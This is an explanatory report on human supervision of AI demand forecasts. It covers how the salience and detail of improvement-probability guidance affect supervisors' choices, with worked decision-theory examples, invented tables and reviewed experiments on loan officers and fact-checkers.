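# How the salience and detail of guidance affect human supervision of AI forecasts

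## The people, the forecast and the guidance

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product customers will buy in a coming period, so that a company knows how much to make, order or ship. In many companies a computer produces the first estimate, using either a modern AI system or an older statistical method. That estimate, before anyone changes it, is the AI forecast. A planner reviews it and may change it, and a supervisor often makes the final decision. Guidance is information or advice that helps these people decide whether to change the forecast, and it can be anything from a one-line warning to a table of past results. In *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) studied the supervisor's decision and focused on two properties of guidance, salience and detail. Salience is how sharply the guidance separates good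 interventions from bad ones, and detail is how finely it breaks down past results.

For example, the AI forecasts that one shop will sell 100 bottles of iced tea next week. The planner knows that the school across the road has a sports day coming and raises the figure to 130. The supervisor sees both numbers and picks one.

If the shop sells 120, the AI forecast is off by 20 and the planner's by 10, so the adjustment helped. If it sells 110, the errors are 10 and 20, so the adjustment hurt, even though the planner was right that the AI forecast was too low. The adjustment helps only if sales are above 115, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) point out in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* that an adjustment in the right direction still increases the error if it is more than twice as large as it should be.

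The supervisor has to choose before anyone knows the sales figure, but might know how similar adjustments turned out in the past. The improvement probability is the share of those adjustments that made the forecast more accurate.

### Why people keep a say

Statistical methods are efficient at finding regular patterns in noisy sales histories. The main argument for keeping people involved is that they hear about one-off events, such as the sports day, that those histories do not contain. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues also write in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that human judgment can be extremely valuable when a disruptive change makes a model's fixed parameters obsolete.

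People also adjust for worse reasons. In their review *Forecasting*, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) report that people see patterns in random movements, lean towards optimism, and sometimes change a forecast to feel that they own it or to justify their role. People also double count. If the AI system already had the school calendar as an input, the planner who adds 30 bottles for the sports day is counting it twice. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, found that adjustments typically improved forecasts for only just over half of products.

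A further reason is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's forecast even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. The term does not cover a planner who rejects a bad AI forecast, or one who rejects a good forecast because of real news about next week. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) summarises the best-known evidence, an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants made a forecast, received an algorithm's forecast and chose which of the two to use. Those who had seen the algorithm make a mistake lost more trust in it than others lost in a human who made the same mistake. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the aversion weakens when people can adjust the algorithm's output, even if only slightly.

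People in the chain can accept, adjust or override the AI forecast, and these terms overlap. Accepting means letting the forecast stand. Adjusting means changing it by judgment, and an adjustment has a direction and a magnitude (here, up by 30 bottles, or 30%). Overriding means replacing the AI forecast with a human one. The planner who types 130 both adjusts and overrides the forecast, while the supervisor who picks 130 only overrides it. This difference matters when interpreting the evidence, because most experiments give people the planner's role, in which they can compromise on a number such as 112 or 117, whereas the supervisor can only choose between the two forecasts.

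### Guidance and restrictiveness

All of this usually happens in a forecasting support system, software that shows past data, produces forecasts and lets people adjust them. In *The design features of forecasting support systems and their effectiveness*, Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2003) saw much evidence that companies combine judgment and computer forecasts poorly in such systems, and asked whether better design could help.

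Designers can try to influence how people use a system in two broad ways, by restricting them or by guiding them. Silver (1991) defines both terms in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support* and in related work on decision support systems, the wider family of software that helps people make decisions. Restrictiveness is how much, and in what way, a system limits the ways its users can go about a decision. Decisional guidance is how much, and in what way, a system guides its users in constructing and carrying out a decision process, by helping them choose and use its functions. Silver (2008) writes more briefly, in *On the Design Features of Decision Support Systems*, that guidance "enlightens, sways, or directs" people as they use the system.

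In the shop, a restrictive system might block any adjustment smaller than 10 bottles, or stop the planner from moving on to the next product without typing a reason for the change. A system that only guides would allow the small adjustment or the missing reason, but would show a warning first. One system can both restrict and guide, and the less it restricts, the more room there is for guidance. Goodwin and colleagues treat restriction and guidance as two ways to move people from how they actually use a system towards how they ought to use it. Either way, the designer has to know how people ought to use it, which is fairly clear for promotions but not for rumours from the sales team.

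Guidance can be unintentional. A screen that lists the planner's 130 first, with the AI's 100 in smaller type underneath, steers the supervisor even if nobody meant it to. Silver counted such inadvertent guidance as part of the subject. *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance* (Parkes, 2010) quotes Silver's conclusion that a designer who adds no guidance has in effect accepted whatever guidance the system gives inadvertently. So a "no guidance" group in an experiment still sees the default screen, which may itself steer their decisions.

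Deliberate guidance is either suggestive, meaning it recommends an action ("choose the AI forecast"), or informative, meaning it supplies relevant facts without recommending an action ("increases like this one have helped 40% of the time"). Goodwin and colleagues wrote suggestive messages for their experiment. One warned people who were about to adjust the forecast for an ordinary month that the change would probably reduce accuracy, and the other advised people who had not adjusted the forecast for a promotion month to consider doing so. Improvement probabilities are informative by this definition, but a supervisor who reads that increases have helped 10% of the time will almost certainly take it as advice against an increase.

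Whether suggestive or informative guidance works better seems to depend on the task. *On the effectiveness of decisional guidance*, a 1996 article by Montazemi and colleagues, reported two experiments with 282 people in all. Suggestive guidance worked better on the simpler task and informative guidance on the more complex one. Goodwin and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people selected a forecasting model. Suggestive guidance produced the best decisions in less time, and users liked it most, but informative guidance taught them more about the problem. For a supervisor who will face the same choice every week for years, that learning may justify somewhat slower decisions.

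Guidance about a forecast is also different from an explanation of it. "The forecast is 100 because the shop sold about 100 in each of the last four weeks" explains where the number came from. "The planner's increases have helped 40% of the time" is guidance on what to do with the number, and a supervisor could act on it without knowing how the AI system works. Morana, Schacht and colleagues (2014), in *Conceptualization and Typology of Guidance in Information Systems*, reviewed guidance and explanations as separate streams of research and said that the lack of common terms made their findings hard to compare. The two can overlap. Parkes lists explanation facilities among the examples of decisional guidance, and a note that the AI forecast leaves out the sports day would both explain the number and help the supervisor decide whether to change it.

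### Salience and detail

Suppose the company has recorded the last 100 adjustments to its drinks forecasts, and calls an adjustment "large" if it changes the AI forecast by more than 20%. The figures are invented.

| Kind of adjustment | Number made | Number that helped | Improvement probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| Increases | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Decreases | 40 | 28 | 70% |
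| Large increases | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Small increases | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Large decreases | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Small decreases | 30 | 19 | 63% |

The further down this table the guidance goes, the more detailed it is. The least detailed version shows the supervisor only the overall figure of 52%. A more detailed one splits the record by direction, and a still more detailed one splits it by both direction and magnitude. For the iced tea, the level of detail changes which forecast the guidance supports. The overall figure very slightly supports the planner's 130, the figure for increases supports the AI's 100, and the figure for large increases supports the planner's 130 again, although all three correctly summarise the same record.

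Khosrowabadi and colleagues use "salience" to mean the difference between the improvement probabilities shown to the supervisor. If increases had helped 40% of the time and decreases 70%, the difference would be 30 percentage points. With figures of 50% and 55%, the guidance would have the same layout and detail, but the difference would be only 5 points, and the supervisor would have much less reason to treat increases and decreases differently. In practice, salience and detail tend to increase together. Splitting the record by size as well as direction widens the range in the table from 30 points to 60, so a comparison of short and long guidance may also compare low and high salience unless the experimenter holds salience fixed.

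Other researchers use "salience" in two other senses, which makes the literature easy to misread. One is visual prominence, meaning how hard it is to overlook something on the screen. The messages in the experiment by Goodwin and colleagues were about as prominent as a message can be, because people had to press a button to confirm that they were going against the advice. People who were advised not to adjust still pressed it more than 77% of the time. The other sense is vividness, the pull of a striking event on memory and attention. Petropoulos and colleagues use the word this way when they write that the salience of rare large errors can make people lose trust in computer forecasts that still deserve it. A supervisor who remembers the one August weekend when the AI forecast left the shelves empty is responding to vividness, and that weekend may appear nowhere on the screen. A 5-point gap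 shown in large red type is visually prominent but has low salience in this report's sense. Evidence about the effect of visual prominence is therefore weak evidence about the effect of gap size, and vice versa.

### The measures

Studies in this area score forecasts, people and process steps, and use a different number for each.

The commonest score for a forecast is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. With $y_t$ for actual sales in period $t$, $f_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of forecasts,

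$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t - f_t|}{y_t}$$

If the AI forecasts sales of 100 bottles in each of two weeks and the shop sells 120 and then 80, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is (20/120 + 20/80)/2, or about 20.8%. Both forecasts missed by 20 bottles, but the slow week counts for more because the formula divides by sales. Low forecasts therefore tend to score better on MAPE than on plain error in bottles. Petropoulos and colleagues note that MAPE is undefined when actual sales are zero, which rules it out for many slow-moving products.

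Improvement probability avoids both problems because it depends only on which of two forecasts was closer in the same week. However, it counts a gain of one bottle the same as a gain of fifty, so a planner could help on 60% of occasions and still make the forecasts worse overall if the errors on the other 40% were large enough.

Weight of advice scores the person. It is the fraction of the distance between someone's first estimate and the advice that they travel when they revise:

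$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A planner who first estimates 130, sees the AI's 100 and settles on 115 has a weight of advice of (115 − 130)/(100 − 130) = 0.5. Zero means ignoring the advice, and one means adopting it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Averaging two independent estimates usually beats using either alone, so 50% is a reasonable benchmark, and people mostly fall short of it.

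People also give too little weight to human advice, so a low weight on an AI forecast shows algorithm aversion only if it is lower than the weight they give a comparable human forecast. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight was 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, a small difference. The averages also depend on the method. These figures exclude rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first estimate, because dividing by such a small gap makes the weight unstable. A pooled calculation that gives more influence to rounds with large gaps produced a weight of 0.55 for the human expert.

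An average can also hide how people use advice. Love and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. The mean weight is 0.3, even though the person never combined the advice with their own estimate. The iced-tea supervisor always has to choose either 100 or 130, and often has no first estimate on record. The share of choices that agree with the guidance is therefore the more natural measure for supervisors.

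Forecast value added scores a step in the process. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines it as the change in a performance metric that one can attribute to a particular step or participant. With MAPE as the metric, it is the error before the step minus the error after it:

$$\text{Forecast value added} = \text{MAPE}_{\text{before}} - \text{MAPE}_{\text{after}}$$

In Gilliland's worked example, a naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales, has a mean absolute percentage error of 50%. The statistical forecast reduces the error to 40%, but managers' overrides raise it to 42%, so the company would have done better without the overrides. Gilliland warns that small differences may be due to chance.

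The same subtraction can score the planner and the supervisor separately. If the AI forecasts had a MAPE of 40%, the planner's revisions 44% and the supervisor's final picks 38%, the planner would score −4 (40 − 44) and the supervisor +6 (44 − 38). A supervisor can therefore be useful even when the planner is poor, provided the supervisor can tell good revisions from bad ones.

### Using guidance, trusting a forecast and being accurate

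When a study reports that guidance "worked", the word can mean that people followed the guidance, that they trusted the AI forecast more, or that the final forecasts had smaller errors.

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. The paper describes reliance as acting on that party's advice, and cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Love and colleagues also review experiments in which people's stated trust in a decision aid poorly predicted how much they used it. A supervisor may distrust the AI system and still pick its forecast every Friday afternoon, because defending the planner's number in Monday's meeting takes more work.

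In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every forecast from an accurate AI system will have a good record even if they lack this ability. Agreement with guidance also doesn't show that the guidance changed the decision, because a supervisor who picks 130 after reading that large increases usually help might have picked 130 anyway. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of which used novices. The interventions in these studies had mixed results, with seven studies reporting a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no clear effect.

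Accuracy depends on whether the guidance is right, whether people follow it, and how much they change the forecast when they adjust it. In the experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, the advice was sound, and people who received it adjusted less often in ordinary months and more often before promotions, as intended. Their forecasts were still not significantly more accurate than those of people who had received no advice.

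## What decision theory says about salience and detail

A supervisor who wants to pick the more accurate forecast as often as possible needs only one number, the improvement probability for adjustments like the one on the screen. Call it $p$. Ignoring ties, the revision is the right choice with probability $p$ and the AI forecast with probability $1-p$. The supervisor should therefore take the revision only if $p > 1-p$, which simplifies to

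$$p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Under this rule, the supervisor accepts or rejects all adjustments of the same kind. If increases have helped 40% of the time, the supervisor should reject every increase, including the 40% that would have helped, because nothing on the screen distinguishes those from the rest. This assumes that future adjustments will resemble past ones and that the supervisor has no other information about the current adjustment.

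### When detail changes a choice

Suppose a company's record of adjustments looks like this. The figures are invented.

| Kind of adjustment | Share of cases | Improvement probability | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large increases | 30% | 40% | AI forecast |
| Small increases | 30% | 45% | AI forecast |
| Large decreases | 20% | 75% | Revision |
| Small decreases | 20% | 45% | AI forecast |

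Overall, adjustments helped 49.5% of the time. A supervisor who sees only that figure should always keep the AI forecast, and will be right 50.5% of the time. Splitting the record by magnitude gives 54% for large adjustments and 45% for small ones, so the supervisor should accept large adjustments and reject small ones. Half the adjustments are large and half are small, so the supervisor is right in 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 55% = 54.5% of cases. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below. The last column is for a supervisor who follows a worse rule, explained further down.

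| Guidance shown | Improvement probabilities | Widest gap | Best choices right | Matching choices right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall figure | 49.5% | none | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| By magnitude | 54%, 45% | 9 points | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| By direction | 42.5%, 60% | 17.5 points | 58.5% | 51.5% |
| By both | 40%, 45%, 75%, 45% | 35 points | 60.5% | 53.4% |

The whole gain from 50.5% to 60.5% comes from large decreases. The supervisor rejects them when given one overall figure, and is right 25% of the time, but accepts them when given full detail, and is right 75% of the time. This 50-point improvement applies to a fifth of the cases, so it raises overall accuracy by 10 points. The figures for the other three kinds don't change any decisions, because all three are below 50% and the supervisor was already keeping the AI forecast. A two-line message giving 75% for large decreases and 43% for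 everything else would work as well as the full table.

According to a Stanford teaching slide, *Value-of-Information*, information has no value if it will not change the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss that someone could achieve by using it optimally. This value is never negative, since the person can always ignore the signal. It can vary greatly between cases, so *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures it both on average and for a single case. In the invented record, full detail is worth 10 points on average, 50 points for a large decrease and nothing for an increase.

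In decision theory, salience has no value of its own, and detail can have none even when the figures differ widely. Suppose one kind of adjustment helps 10% of the time and another helps 45% of the time. That 35-point gap is as wide as the widest in the table, but the supervisor should keep the AI forecast in both cases and could have done so without seeing either figure. Figures of 48% and 52% do change a choice, but if the two kinds are equally common, the supervisor chooses the better forecast only 2 percentage points more often. Detail is worth much only if some fairly common kind of adjustment helps well over half the time when adjustments overall help less than half the time, or the reverse.

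Spread still matters in a weaker sense. The statistician Blackwell called one source of information more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, someone using it can achieve every result they could achieve with the other. By this definition, the full table is more informative than the overall figure because the supervisor can always average the rows. The split by direction is also more informative than the split by magnitude, as long as all that matters is whether the revision helped. Its two figures, 42.5% and 60%, lie outside the other two, 45% and 54%, so randomly blurring the wider pair could reproduce the narrower one. Wider guidance of this kind is never worse for an ideal supervisor, though it may be no better.

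### Supervisors who match probabilities

Real people often don't follow all-or-nothing rules. When they repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will come up, many guess each outcome about as often as it occurs, which is called probability matching. A supervisor who did this would accept 75% of large decreases and 40% of large increases.

If the supervisor accepts a share $p$ of the revisions and has no way of telling the good ones from the bad ones, the acceptances are right $p$ of the time and the rejections $1-p$ of the time. The share of right choices is then

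$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

while the best rule gets $\tfrac{1}{2} + |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. At 55% the matcher is right 50.5% of the time instead of 55%, which is a tenth of the available advantage over tossing a coin. At 75% the matcher gets half of that advantage, and at 90% four fifths. Figures far from one half therefore help matchers disproportionately. In the invented record, a matcher with full detail is right about 53.4% of the time, which is less than an ideal supervisor achieves with the split by magnitude alone.

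*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to break this loss down. Its framework has a human recommender, an AI recommender and a decision-maker who picks between the two, as the supervisor does. The baseline is the score from always following the human or always following the AI, whichever scores higher, which is 50.5% here. The benchmark is the best score possible using the information about each case, which is 60.5% here. A supervisor could therefore gain up to 10 points over the baseline, and the matcher gains about 3.

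The matcher loses the other 7 points partly by accepting too many revisions and partly by accepting the wrong ones. It accepts 49.5% of revisions, while the best rule accepts only 20%. A supervisor who accepted as many as the matcher but chose them as well as possible would be right 57.6% of the time, so accepting too many accounts for about 3 of the points. The other 4 come from accepting the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. Telling supervisors in a single sentence that most revisions don't help might reduce reliance loss, but only guidance that separates the kinds of revision can reduce discrimination loss.

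Guo and colleagues also object to judging appropriate reliance by whether each recommendation turned out to be correct. Even the ideal supervisor in this example picks the worse forecast 39.5% of the time. An experimenter using that standard would count those choices as misplaced trust, even though they were good decisions for someone who could not know next week's sales.

### When errors differ in size

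The one-half rule maximises the number of right choices, but most companies care more about the size of the errors. Suppose (again with invented figures) that one kind of increase helps 40% of the time. A helpful increase brings the forecast 30 bottles closer to actual sales, and a harmful one moves it 10 bottles further away. On average, accepting these increases cuts the error by 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 6 bottles, even though most of them make the forecast worse.

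With $G$ for the average gain when a revision helps and $L$ for the average loss when it hurts, the supervisor should accept if $pG > (1-p)L$, or

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

In this case the threshold is 25%. It would be 50% if gains and losses were equal. The formula also works when gains and losses are measured in money, so if empty shelves cost far more than leftover stock, the supervisor should accept some increases to the forecast that usually make it less accurate.

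The size of an adjustment also limits how much a wrong decision about it can matter. Moving a forecast by 5 bottles can't raise or lower its error by more than 5 bottles. Guo and colleagues score decisions by payoff for a similar reason. If both recommenders are equally poor, it makes no difference how often the decision-maker follows either one. A column with the average gain and average loss beside each improvement probability would let a supervisor apply the formula.

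### Private knowledge and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined an equation that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. On learning that the professor had just broken a leg, any sensible person would abandon that forecast. The example has become the standard justification for overriding a statistical forecast. The override is justified because the broken leg is certain, the equation does not include it, and it almost settles the outcome.

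Most news is weaker than a broken leg, and Bayes' rule shows how strong it has to be. Let $\lambda$ be how many times likelier the supervisor would be to hear this news if the revision were going to help than if it were going to hurt. The supervisor should accept the revision if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \lambda > 1$$

For a large increase in the invented record, where $p$ is 40%, $\lambda$ has to exceed 1.5. If such adjustments had helped only 10% of the time, it would have to exceed 9. Rejecting a large decrease requires news that is three times as likely if the revision is going to hurt as if it is going to help. If a planner raised a forecast because of a school's sports day, a phone call saying that the school has cancelled it would easily meet that standard, but a feeling that the planner sounded confident probably wouldn't.

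The news also has to show how this adjustment differs from the ones in the record. If planners usually raise forecasts because of local events, the 40% figure already reflects how such increases turn out, and hearing about another event adds little. Amin and colleagues call this kind of double counting between a person and an AI system correlation neglect, and in their model it can make an informative AI signal harmful. If the overlap in evidence is small, people gain from seeing the signal despite the double counting. If it is intermediate, a weak AI system makes their decisions worse and only a strong one makes them better. If it is large, they never do better with the signal than without it.

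Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study when a human limit on an algorithm's output improves it. For example, a pricing system recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, and the manager caps it at $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. They prove that such caps usually bring no benefit if the algorithm gets closer to the best decision as data accumulate and the human's knowledge does not. They find three exceptions: the algorithm lacks knowledge of the market (such as the competitor's price), it assumes the wrong model, or its data contain errors. The first is close to Meehl's case. In the other two, a supervisor can have good reason to override the algorithm without any news about next week, for instance after learning that someone entered last month's sales twice.

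In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many broken-leg exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. Improvement probabilities partly guard against this because they show how often the planner's earlier reasons turned out to be good enough.

### Why presentation could matter

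An ideal supervisor would make the same choices however the software laid out the figures. Psychology and behavioural economics give several reasons to expect the layout to affect real supervisors' choices.

In *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (2012), the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed that people compare the payoffs of their options in each possible situation and give extra weight to the situations where the contrast is greatest. One version measures contrast as the difference between the two payoffs divided by the sum of the payoffs and a small constant. Suppose that in one week out of five the AI forecast misses by 40 bottles and the revision by 5, while in the other four the AI misses by 10 and the revision by 20. The AI forecast is slightly better, with an average error of 16 against 17. But ignoring the constant, the contrast is 35/45,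 or 0.78, in the rare week and 10/30, or 0.33, in the ordinary weeks. If the supervisor multiplies the weight of ordinary weeks by 0.7, the rare week's share of the total weight rises from 20% to about 26%. The average error then seems to be 17.9 for the AI and 16.1 for the revision, so the supervisor picks the revision.

This theory is about payoffs, so applying it to gaps between improvement probabilities is an analogy. If the analogy holds, wide gaps attract attention, but that attention is not always useful. On the same measure, the contrast is 0.30 between 40% and 75%, and 0.64 between 10% and 45%. The second pair would stand out more, even though the guidance is to use the AI forecast at both 10% and 45%.

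People also neglect base rates. They judge a case by how convincing its details are and forget how often such cases turn out well. Suppose planners have a persuasive story for 60% of the large increases that help and 50% of those that hurt. A persuasive story then raises the probability that an increase will help from the base rate of 40% to only 44%, so the supervisor should still reject it. A supervisor who ignores the base rate and starts from 50% arrives at 55% and accepts. The obvious remedy is to show the base rate on the screen next to the story, though this works only if the supervisor uses it.

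Anchoring is the tendency for a first number to pull later judgments towards it. Suppose the overall figure is 40% and the figure for this kind of adjustment is 55%. A supervisor who reads the overall figure first and moves only halfway towards the specific one ends up at 47.5% and wrongly rejects the revision. If the specific figure were 75%, moving halfway would give 57.5%, and the supervisor would rightly accept the revision. A mistaken estimate does harm only when it puts the supervisor on the wrong side of 50%, so figures far from 50% leave more room for error. This is probably the best theoretical argument for salience. Later experiments on supervisors have reported both anchoring on the mean and overoptimism.

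More detail can overload the supervisor. Four figures take longer to read than two, and the supervisor has to find the right row, possibly for hundreds of products. In the invented record, splitting by magnitude as well as direction raises the best score by only 2 percentage points, from 58.5% to 60.5%. That gain would disappear if the longer table led the supervisor to give up and guess in one case out of five.

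### The case for less detail

Each split also means that each figure is based on fewer past cases. Suppose small decreases really help 45% of the time, but the company has recorded only 20 of them. There is a 25% chance that more than half of those 20 helped, in which case the guidance would recommend the wrong forecast. With 100 recorded cases, the chance is about 13%. Al-Najjar and Pai model decision-makers who deliberately use coarse rules to avoid fitting such noise. In their model, how coarse a rule should be depends mainly on the amount of data, and higher stakes can favor a coarser rule.

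A different argument applies even when the figures are perfectly accurate. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) models a person who sees a case, forms a judgment, receives a message about an AI system's score and then makes a yes-or-no decision. The person may misuse the score in almost any way, as long as a higher score never makes a "yes" less likely. The designer wants the person to decide as an ideal reasoner would, and can choose only how finely to report the score.

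Suppose an ideal reasoner would approve a loan at any score above 50, but the loan officer gives the AI too little weight and would reject an applicant who scores 51. If the system reports only "above 50", the officer can't tell 51 from 95, so he or she judges the applicant by the average of the scores above 50 and approves the loan. Merging scores this way removes some of the disagreement between the officer and the ideal reasoner. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the officer's own judgment of the case, some message with only two possible values always does better than the full score for anyone who doesn't use the score ideally. If the designer doesn't know that judgment, the best cut-off is approximately the score at which someone relying on the AI alone would switch from no to yes. The approximation is good if small shifts in the cut-off hardly affect who follows the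 message, and if the people who follow it resemble the rest.

They tested this on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged real applications for which the researchers knew whether the borrower had repaid on time, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Each made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
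|---|---|
| No AI signal | 68% |
| AI score from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The theory predicted that 50 would be the best cut-off. Specialists who saw the message at that cut-off were 4 points more accurate than with the full score, or 2.9 points after adjusting for differences between applications, and they decided about 7% faster. The messages at 30 and 70 were just as brief and did not help, so brevity alone can't explain the result. The order in which specialists saw the application and the AI signal made no systematic difference, which counts against anchoring on whichever came first. Given a choice at the end, 69 specialists preferred the full score, 45 a two-part message and 35 no AI.

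The best cut-off may differ from person to person. Dreyfuss and Hoong fitted a model to the specialists' past decisions and used it to predict that about 45% of them would do better with a cut-off other than 50, and that personal cut-offs would add 2.5 points on average. They have registered a further experiment with personalised signals in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025).

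The supervisor's equivalent would be a message such as "adjustments like this one have usually helped" or "have usually hurt". The company would still calculate the message from the full four-way record, so only the display would lose detail. An ideal supervisor would be right 60.5% of the time with either the message or the table. A matcher who worked out the average probability behind each message and matched it would still be right only about 53% of the time, so the message helps only if people treat it as something to follow. It also hides information that a supervisor with private knowledge needs. Adjustments that help 10% of the time and those that help 45% of the time would get the same warning, although much weaker private evidence would justify accepting the second kind.

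That drawback didn't arise in the loan experiment. The AI system had all the information that the specialists had, and always following it would have produced 82% correct decisions, so departing from it made decisions worse on average. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied a task in which people had something to add. Participants judged whether factual statements were true, using an AI system's probability estimates, and could look things up. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they were right 62% of the time.

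Coarsening the AI's probability made almost no difference to accuracy in this setting. Participants were right 72.3% of the time when they saw the exact probability, 72.5% when they saw one of only three possible values, and 68.9% with no AI assessment. According to Agarwal and colleagues, full detail is best if, for every pair of AI probabilities, people are at least as accurate on average when they see each one separately as when they see only the average of the two. The results fitted that pattern, even though the fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight and spent about 40% less time on statements where the AI was certain than on those where its probability was 50%.

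The two experiments also differed in wording. The loan specialists read a "yes" or "no", which sounds like a recommendation, while the fact-checkers always saw a probability, even when it could take only three values. Some of the benefit in the loan experiment may therefore have come from a clear instruction at the right cut-off. A supervisor who often hears real news about next week is closer to the fact-checkers' position, and could lose more from a screen that shows only yes or no.

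## Experiments on supervisors who choose between forecasts

Khosrowabadi and colleagues ran two laboratory studies of how supervisors choose between an AI forecast and a planner's revision. This account relies on the published abstract, which gives the direction of each result but no sample or effect sizes.

In the first study, supervisors saw improvement probabilities aggregated across kinds of adjustment. Their choices showed overoptimism and mean anchoring.

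Overoptimism most naturally means expecting adjustments to help more often than they have in the past. If past adjustments helped 40% of the time and a supervisor acts as though the figure were 55%, the supervisor will pick every revision and be right 40% of the time instead of 60%. Mean anchoring is harder to interpret. In research on stock ordering, the term describes people who order too close to average demand. The equivalent here would be to treat each revision as though it were an average one. An ideal supervisor who has only a single overall figure does the same. It is a mistake only when other information, such as the size of the revision, gives a reason to move away from the average.

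The second study split the guidance by the direction and magnitude of the adjustment. At the same level of detail, supervisors did not differ significantly in how much they used the less and more salient versions. When the guidance was more salient, adding detail increased its use.

Fildes and colleagues describe the guidance as "behavioral nudges". A nudge usually changes the presentation of a choice but not its options or payoffs. Improvement probabilities also give supervisors information, so a supervisor who follows a figure of 90% may simply be making a good decision.

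### How far the results go

The results don't fully support the conclusion that companies should add rows to the guidance and ignore how far apart the figures are.

A non-significant difference is not evidence of no difference, because an ordinary p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour (Halsey, 2025, *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*). In an invented example, 200 supervisors each make one choice. Of the 100 who see less salient guidance, 60% follow it, and of the 100 who see more salient guidance, 66% do. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +19 percentage points, so the result is not significant, but it is compatible with an effect large enough for any company to care about.

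*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends equivalence testing for this situation. The researcher decides what difference would be too small to matter and tests whether the data rule out anything larger. If the limit were 5 points either way, the invented experiment would need about 500 supervisors in each group, even if the two groups behaved identically.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little effect. Suppose the less salient guidance shows 30% and 70%, and the more salient guidance shows 10% and 90%. An ideal supervisor makes the same choices with both, because each figure stays on the same side of 50%. A supervisor who matches probabilities would follow the guidance 70% of the time with the first pair and 90% with the second. An experiment with 100 people in each group would very probably detect a difference that large. So if the study used figures spaced like these and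 a reasonably large sample, the null result is some evidence against probability matching.

Using guidance is also different from being accurate. Let $u$ be the share of choices that follow the guidance and $q$ the probability that the choice it favours is the better one. If supervisors cannot tell when the guidance is wrong, the share of right choices is

$$uq + (1-u)(1-q)$$

and a rise of $\Delta u$ in use changes it by $\Delta u\,(2q-1)$. Suppose use goes up from 60% to 80%. If $q$ is 55%, the share of right choices rises by only 2 points, from 51% to 53%. If $q$ is 90%, it rises by 16 points, from 58% to 74%. Salience can therefore affect accuracy even if it has no effect on use. A supervisor who follows the guidance 60% of the time will be right more often when the figures are far from one half. The formula also shows that if the record no longer describes current adjustments and $q$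 has fallen below one half, getting supervisors to use the guidance more makes their choices worse.

More detail increased use when the guidance was more salient. This does not show that detail has no effect when the figures are close together. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a 2005 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, warns against concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. Suppose detail raised use by 10 points with salient guidance and by 5 points with less salient guidance, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first effect would be significant, but the difference between them would be 5 points with a standard error of about 5.7, which could easily be chance. A study has to test that difference directly to show that the effect of detail depends on salience.

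Even if the detail result is real, the added detail may not have caused it. Finer splits tend to produce more extreme figures, so supervisors may have responded to those figures rather than to the extra rows. An experiment to isolate the effect of detail would have to add rows without moving any figure further from one half.

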